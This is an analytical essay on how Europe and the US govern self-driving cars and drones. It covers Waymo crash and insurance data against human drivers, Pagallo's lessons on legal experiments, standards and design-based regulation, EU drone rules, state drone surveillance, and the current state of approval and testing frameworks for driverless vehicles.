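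Waymo's cars are hard to compare with human drivers because their crashes are reported differently. Since 2021 American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included almost any physical contact. Human drivers don't report many of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues, whose work the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) funded, therefore read the reports of 736 incidents from several companies. Ignoring the high cost of the cars' sensors, they judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of the incidents to the police.

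Those included 64 crashes of Waymo cars with no driver, over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison and announced the latest results in September (Waymo, 2026). Insurance claims are a third source of evidence. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to count claims by other people against Waymo's cars over 25.3 million miles. They found nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, compared with the roughly 75 and 25 that human drivers would have produced.

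| Study | Driverless miles | Difference from human drivers | Who did or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, to December 2024 | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police; 81% fewer injury crashes | IIHS, using mileage from Waymo |
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | Waymo |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property damage claims; 92% fewer bodily injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo |

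Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers depend heavily on which human drivers are chosen. For San Francisco, IIHS puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an estimate for injury crashes that people never report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most. The IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo's cars generally didn't go. Both sources still found that Waymo had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, by 76% on the IIHS figures and 90% on Waymo's.

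Some of the reduction in injuries comes from cars driving empty, since 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody on board. But empty cars can't explain all of it, because airbags go off whether or not a Waymo has passengers, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles at the rate in the IIHS study, so a comparison should soon become informative.

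These records are also relevant to the dilemma of whom a self-driving car should harm when it can't avoid a crash. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes, so there was no choice of whom to hit. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only ten crashes. Pagallo was probably right that lawmakers had more urgent problems, although engineers still need to decide what the car should do in the rare case where the dilemma arises.

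Insurers need more than a good average. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, looks at how to price cover for a driverless fleet in a particular city. Actuaries usually mix the city's own record with the average for all cities:

estimated rate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate

Z lies between 0 and 1, and gets closer to 1 as the city's record grows. Suppose a city has had 4 crashes per million miles and the average is 6. If Z is 0.46, the estimate is about 5.1. If Z is 0.12, the city's good record barely lowers the estimate, to about 5.8.

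Those two values of Z are the highest and lowest that Jang found for four metropolitan areas, using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Even the best-documented city's record therefore got less than half the weight. A new city has no record, and each software update may change the risk the insurer has agreed to cover. The data now show that Waymo's cars cause fewer claims on average, but insurers still have to guess part of the price of covering them in a new city.

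So Pagallo's forecast has partly come true, but only for one company. Other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash reported by every company that files with the federal regulator, but it doesn't measure how often their cars crash. About 35% of the incidents reported by Cruise, a Waymo rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, were serious enough that someone might have told the police, compared with 18% for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, these figures don't show which company's cars were more dangerous.

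In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute wants better federal monitoring, and its researchers recommend requiring companies to report their mileage by month and location.

This suggests an addition to Pagallo's first lesson. The useful data came from taxis on ordinary city streets and from a federal order to report crashes, which is a primary rule. Suspending rules lets companies gather experience, but it doesn't make them share it. A government that opens its roads to a trial should require crash reports and mileage in return.

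### Compromise over standards

Pagallo's second lesson is about the disagreements that remain after experiments. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that even a hard case has one right answer, which lawyers can find by reading the law as a morally coherent whole. Hart thought some cases call for a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests. Pagallo leans towards Hart's view, and concludes that tolerance, rather than justice, is the fundamental virtue of the institutions that make these rules.

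Pagallo applies this mainly to standards, because carmakers sell the same models in many countries. If governments agree on a common legal standard for connected devices, people everywhere get the same protection. Otherwise, each country will defend its own standard for sovereignty or commercial advantage. Besides technical and legal standards, people need social standards for deciding whether to trust the cars, and what he calls epistemic standards, or ways of understanding how people and cars interact.

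The American crash reports show why he was right to include the last of these. Regulators had to decide what counts as a crash. Counting every scrape produced a very full record, but most of the incidents had no equivalent in the police data on human drivers. In June 2025 the regulators raised the threshold for reporting property damage, which makes comparison with human drivers easier but loses some detail. Neither definition is uniquely correct, so tolerance seems appropriate.

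Compromise is less appropriate when one side bears the danger. Manufacturers, insurers and regulators can bargain over how much risk a self-driving car may impose, but the cyclist who will face that risk usually has no part in the negotiations. Pagallo accepts that we need an idea of justice to judge whether a compromise is reasonable, but he doesn't say which one. Without such an idea, we can't use tolerance to judge when a compromise has gone too far, so it is hard to see how tolerance could be more fundamental than justice.

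### Rules built into the car

The third lesson concerns techno-regulation, which means steering behaviour through the design of a product or place instead of the threat of a penalty. A speed bump, for example, makes speeding unpleasant whatever drivers think of the law, whereas a speed limit is a rule backed by a fine.

Pagallo distinguishes three aims that such designs can have:

- Some encourage people to change their behaviour, for instance by rewarding them with services or a better reputation.
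- Others reduce the harm once something has gone wrong, as airbags do, without affecting how people drive.
- The most ambitious make harmful conduct impossible. His example is a car that stops or limits its own speed in response to the driver's health and the surroundings.

Pagallo is most critical of designs that make harmful conduct impossible. Legal rules are often vague on purpose, and software may not leave room to interpret them. No rule can fit every case, so a machine that always enforces a rule will sometimes enforce it wrongly. A driver who can't break a rule also has less reason to think about what it means or whether it is fair. Pagallo regards much of this as paternalism and doubts that it always works. For example, people soon wrote software to defeat the copy protection that film companies put on DVDs.

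The EU's rules on speed assistance avoid most of these objections. New models have needed the system since July 2022, and all new cars since July 2024. It works out the speed limit and warns a driver who exceeds it, or pushes back through the accelerator pedal. The driver can override it by pressing harder, whether to get someone to hospital or just because they are late. The driver can also switch it off, although it comes on again the next time the car starts. In Pagallo's terms, lawmakers took a technology that could have made speeding impossible and used it only to encourage people to slow down.

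Self-driving cars don't allow the same compromise, because there is no driver to override the system. The designers decide how the car treats speed limits. Waymo says its cars are designed to follow the limit, and passengers can't make them go faster.

Pagallo's worry about autonomy has less force here than his worry about rigid rules, since someone who takes a taxi has already given up control of its speed. A human driver who finds a broken-down lorry blocking the lane will cross a solid white line to get round it, and most police officers would overlook the offence. The designers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance whether it may do the same. If the traffic code makes no exception, they must either program the car to break the law or leave it stuck behind the lorry.

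## Why does Europe govern drones differently from self-driving cars?

The European Union writes most of the rules for flying drones in Italy, but Italy's own Highway Code governs self-driving cars there. Pagallo and Bassi (2020) discuss this difference in *The Governance of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)*, a paper on how the EU governs civilian drones. Eleonora Bassi, a researcher at the Polytechnic of Turin, had already published several articles on drone law. Pagallo and Bassi find that the EU regulates drones in three ways and argue that it needs all three.

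### A decade of national drone rules

The 2008 EU regulation, which Pagallo had thought broad enough to include drones, set rules only for those with an operating mass above 150 kg. Most civilian drones weigh far less. Each country's aviation authority regulated the lighter drones for the next ten years.

Italy's aviation authority, ENAC, repeatedly issued detailed rules and prohibitions. In his 2016 article on self-driving cars, Pagallo adapted an old joke about computer security to suggest that the only legal drone in Italy would be one switched off, set in concrete and locked in a lead-lined room under armed guard. Differences between national rules also burdened companies. A company that inspected bridges in Turin had to learn a second set of rules if it wanted to work in Lyon as well.

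In 2018 the EU replaced the old regulation with Regulation 2018/1139, which covers drones of almost every size. It gives most rule-making power to the European Commission and the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. National governments can still grant some exemptions.

### One flight under three models

Suppose a company wants to send a pilotless drone to look for cracks in a bridge in Turin. Its camera will also record people walking across. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* (Hartmann, Jueptner and colleagues, 2022) describes a European research project, RAPID, that planned similar inspections in ports.

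Aviation law determines whether the drone may fly. The Commission's 2019 operating rules sort flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no prior permission, those in the specific category normally need it, and the certified category is for the most dangerous flights. The bridge inspection belongs in the specific category because no pilot controls the drone. The company has to work out what could go wrong, such as losing the satellite signal between tall buildings, and then get authorisation from ENAC.

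EASA influences drone flights through binding rules and guidance. It drafts technical rules at the Commission's request, and the Commission can't change them without consulting it. The guidance isn't binding, but it includes a method for assessing a flight's risks, so a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets the binding rules. Pagallo and Bassi think this guidance is extremely important. EASA prepares it with operators and national experts, so it can learn from past flights.

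Data protection law applies because the camera records people who could be identified. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the authors' example of co-regulation, in which legislators set the goals and the regulated parties choose and justify the means under public supervision. The GDPR has six groups of principles:

- The company must handle the images lawfully, fairly and transparently.
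- It must collect them for a stated purpose and not use them for something incompatible.
- It must collect no more than it needs.
- It must keep them accurate.
- It must not keep them in identifiable form for longer than necessary.
- It must keep them secure.

The regulation lets the company choose how to do this. It could blur faces, fly underneath the bridge, or delete the film once engineers have examined the cracks. But it must be able to show the data protection authority that its choices satisfy the principles. If the flight poses a high risk to people's rights, the company must also assess that risk beforehand. The reasoning is that nobody understands the risks of a company's data processing better than the company. That may be true, but the company also has the most to gain from judging those risks to be small, so the system depends on active supervision.

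Legal experiments are the third model. Suppose the company later wants several drones to share their positions with each other and with passing ships, but no common standard exists for the messages. A legislator can't sensibly impose a standard that nobody has tried. In January 2019 the port of Antwerp opened what Pagallo and Bassi describe as the first special zone for drones in open labs, to test standards that let different communication systems work together. Part of the work at an open lab in Turin is on the rules and standards drones should follow to respect people's privacy.

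The authors think experiments are particularly needed where regulators lack data. When EASA proposed rules for managed drone airspace in 2020, it admitted that it didn't have enough data for a thorough quantitative safety assessment, and made a qualitative one instead.

### Working from the middle

Pagallo and Bassi call their approach "middle-out", a term they take from computer science. Engineers who upgrade an existing system have to work within its constraints, so they can't design everything from scratch or let each component develop on its own. In law, a middle-out approach connects legislation from the top with self-regulation from the bottom. It does this through arrangements such as test sites, where companies experiment within limits that lawmakers have set.

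Of the three models, aviation law is the strictest, data protection law leaves more choice, and experiments leave the most. Pagallo and Bassi argue that people needn't lose protection as the rules become looser. Under the GDPR, legislators still decide what companies must achieve, and public authorities supervise them. Lawmakers still decide where an experiment happens and on what conditions.

This argument is convincing for data protection. A strict rule that drones must stay 30 metres away from people would not stop an operator from filming them with a zoom lens. A duty to record no more than the job requires would protect people on the bridge better, while letting the operator choose how to comply.

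The argument is weaker for experiments. Pagallo and Bassi acknowledge that experiments have no agreed list of principles like the six in the GDPR. The boundary of a test zone protects people outside it, but people inside depend on the conditions that lawmakers attach, such as insurance, permits and consent to the use of personal data. Pagallo and Bassi add that experiments should be combined with aviation and data protection law. That would protect people inside the zone, but they leave unclear which rules the zone relaxes, as Pagallo's 2016 article does.

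### Where the models fit badly together

The authors suggest that aviation law and data protection law complement each other, but admit three problems with this.

The first is a "chicken and egg dilemma" about risk assessments. The company inspecting the bridge may have to assess both the flight's safety and its effect on privacy, and the result of each assessment can change the other. Flying early in the morning would keep most pedestrians out of the footage, but the light might be too poor for the drone to detect a cable. Flying at midday would be safer but record more people. Neither law makes clear which assessment should come first.

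This seems manageable for a single flight, since the company can revise its plan until both assessments are favorable. It is harder if ENAC and the data protection authority each insist on changes that the other dislikes. A joint procedure would probably help more than a rule about which assessment comes first.

The second problem is that drones raise many legal questions beyond personal data and air safety, in areas such as criminal law, public security, insurance, telecommunications and compensation for injuries. National law governs many of these questions, so each of those could have up to 27 different answers. If the drone falls on a pedestrian in Turin, her claim against its operator depends largely on Italian law. Even within one country, the answer may not be obvious. In their *Foreword to Issue 2/2024* of a Turin law journal, De Caria, Druetta and colleagues (2024) thought it still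 unsettled how tort law, which developed with traditional aircraft in mind, applies to commercial drones.

Pagallo and Bassi hoped that the planned rules for managed drone airspace, known as U-space, would cover some of these gaps. Those rules, set out in Regulation 2021/664, have applied since January 2023. They let governments designate areas where drone operators must use digital services that authorise flights, identify drones, show airspace restrictions and report nearby traffic. This should help to prevent collisions, but the rules don't settle what compensation an injured pedestrian can claim.

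The third problem is that aviation law may adapt too slowly to new technology, even with EASA's guidance. The Commission amended its 2019 operating rules within a year to add standard scenarios for common flights, so detailed rules can change fairly quickly. But drones may change faster. Hartmann and colleagues warn that a drone that adapts its own behaviour in a crowded environment could react in more ways than engineers can currently manage. Such drones would have the unpredictability that Pagallo associated with self-driving cars in 2013.

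### Surveillance by the state

All three models concern civilian operators. Pagallo and Bassi set aside state-operated drones, which worried Brendan Gogarty most. In his 2012 commentary, Gogarty argued that existing law does very little to limit drone surveillance.

He starts from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which guards could watch any prisoner at any time without the prisoner knowing. Prisoners would behave well because someone might be watching. Gogarty thought drones could have a similar effect on a whole society. A fixed camera is usually visible, and a protester who covers his face can become anonymous again when he leaves a march, but a drone could follow him home without his noticing.

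Richard Posner argued that a secret photograph does no harm if nobody uses it and its subject never finds out. Gogarty replied that the harm comes from not knowing whether anybody is watching, which may lead people to avoid a meeting or a protest. Courts can't easily prevent this, because they usually act after someone has proved a loss, and a person who doesn't know about the surveillance can't sue. In his view, privacy legislation focuses too much on what officials do with recordings and too little on how much they can watch. He wanted legislatures to limit that capacity in advance.

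Gogarty's evidence for the effect on democracy is thin, as he partly concedes. Small studies found that people change their behaviour when they might be watched. For example, students avoided forbidden websites if somebody could check their browsing history. But research on whether public cameras reduce crime gave conflicting results, and he thought it impossible to measure their effect on a whole population. Legislators can still prohibit the police from following peaceful protesters home, even if nobody can measure these effects precisely.

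The accountability rules that Pagallo and Bassi describe meet only part of this concern. They apply before a flight as well as after it, and they limit what an operator may collect, so Gogarty's description of privacy law doesn't quite fit Europe today. But they largely don't cover the police, because Regulation 2018/1139 generally excludes police aircraft and the GDPR excludes police work against crime. A separate 2016 EU directive requires the police to show that their use of personal data is necessary and to assess high risks in advance.

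Even where accountability rules apply, they cover each operator separately. Ten public bodies could each justify their own drones and together watch almost every street. Gogarty cared about this combined effect, but nobody has to assess it. The AI Act comes closer to his proposal by banning the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. However, it doesn't limit how many drones the police can fly.

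### Why cars took a different route

The EU also has common rules for cars, and Pagallo and Bassi list those on vehicle approval, defective products, consumer sales and motor insurance. But traffic law is national, and so is most of the law on compensation. To allow tests of self-driving cars, Spain changed its own rules in 2015, Belgium in 2016, Italy in 2018 and France in 2019. Cars also had nothing like EASA's guidance, because governments were still working out the binding rules that such guidance would explain.

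The contrast is narrower than the word "centralised" suggests.

| Legal question | Drones | Self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design safe enough to sell? | EU rules | EU rules |
| How and where may it operate? | Mostly EU rules | Mostly national traffic law |
| Who permits a particular operation? | National authorities, under EU rules | National authorities, under national rules |
| What may its cameras record? | EU data protection law | EU data protection law |
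| What can an injured stranger claim? | Mostly national law, alongside EU rules on products and insurance | Mostly national law, alongside EU rules on products and insurance |

Europe's rules for drones and self-driving cars differ mainly over permission to operate. The justification for common rules in Regulation 2018/1139 is that aviation is largely transnational. This is a good reason for regulating airliners in common, but a weak one for small drones. A drone that inspects a bridge in Turin never leaves the city, whereas a lorry may cross three countries in a day. Cross-border travel therefore doesn't explain why the EU adopted common rules on permission to operate for drones before lorries.

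The difference probably has more to do with history. When drones arrived, aviation had a European agency, EASA, and, as Pagallo and Bassi note, a long tradition of checking that designs are safe. Drones also have to share the sky with airliners, which EASA was already regulating. Self-driving cars, by contrast, came under national traffic codes that police and courts were used to applying. National drone rules were only a few years old and unpopular with the industry, so governments had less reason to defend them than their traffic codes.

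The AI Act doesn't explain the difference, because it mostly leaves drones to aviation legislation, just as it leaves cars to vehicle-approval legislation. When the Commission writes new rules under either, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, calls the Act a central element of the EU framework for self-driving cars, but the Act affects the driving system only indirectly.

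### Is a European framework for self-driving cars still far off?

In 2020 Pagallo and Bassi wrote that Europe was far from even beginning to imagine a "quasi-federal" framework for the use of self-driving cars. Under such a framework, the EU would set the main rules, much as a federal government does.

The EU has since moved much closer to common rules for the cars themselves. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get EU approval for driverless vehicles with specific uses, but only in small series, according to a draft regulation reproduced in Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). In March 2026 the Commission lifted the limit on numbers for self-parking cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported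 that in June a United Nations body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027. Manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, and keep monitoring the vehicles on the road.

Some people think approval is already too centralised. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one country's approval. The committee may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The case shows that a single approval decision can apply across Europe, though it doesn't test how Europe will treat driverless cars, because Tesla's system still needs a driver to supervise it.

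Approval lets a manufacturer sell a vehicle, but traffic law determines whether anyone may use it without a driver. Suppose a company has an approved delivery van that needs nobody on board. Simmons & Simmons' account of national laws suggests how differently it would fare:

- In Germany the van could operate in an approved area, provided that a technical supervisor could switch it off at any time. The supervisor needs a driving licence and an engineering qualification.
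- In France it could operate on predefined routes or in predefined zones.
- In Sweden the company could get a permit for a test, and the law would treat whoever activated the system as the driver.
- In Finland the van would need a driver, but the law doesn't say where the driver has to be, so tests with a driver outside the vehicle are possible.
- In Italy the company could apply to test it. The first public tests took place in Turin and Parma in 2019, and a driverless test on a motorway followed in April 2025.

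Italy's Highway Code still defines vehicles as machines "guided by man". Lawyers could argue that a remote supervisor guides the van, or that nobody does, so the code doesn't cover it. This is a hard case in Pagallo's sense, and EU approval of the van wouldn't resolve it.

European countries are still adding their own laws on self-driving cars. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg to Introduce Legal Framework For Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that Luxembourg announced its framework in June 2026. In the same month, 18 member states, including Italy and Luxembourg, agreed to work on common permit principles and cross-border tests, according to the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026). Electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) notes that the declaration isn't binding. The work will build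 on national frameworks and aim for countries to recognise each other's approvals, according to the Council of the EU's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

The 2020 statement is out of date in one respect, since most EU governments have begun to consider a common framework. But Pagallo and Bassi were writing about the use of self-driving cars, and they are still right about that, because no EU law entitles an approved driverless van to travel from Turin to Munich.

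Mutual recognition looks more achievable than a European traffic code, and drones offer a precedent. A drone operator authorised in one country can fly in another once the second country confirms that the safety measures suit the new location. But drone authorities can trust each other's decisions partly because they all apply the same EU rules. Governments that want the same for cars would first have to agree on what a driverless vehicle must be able to do in traffic and who must supervise it.
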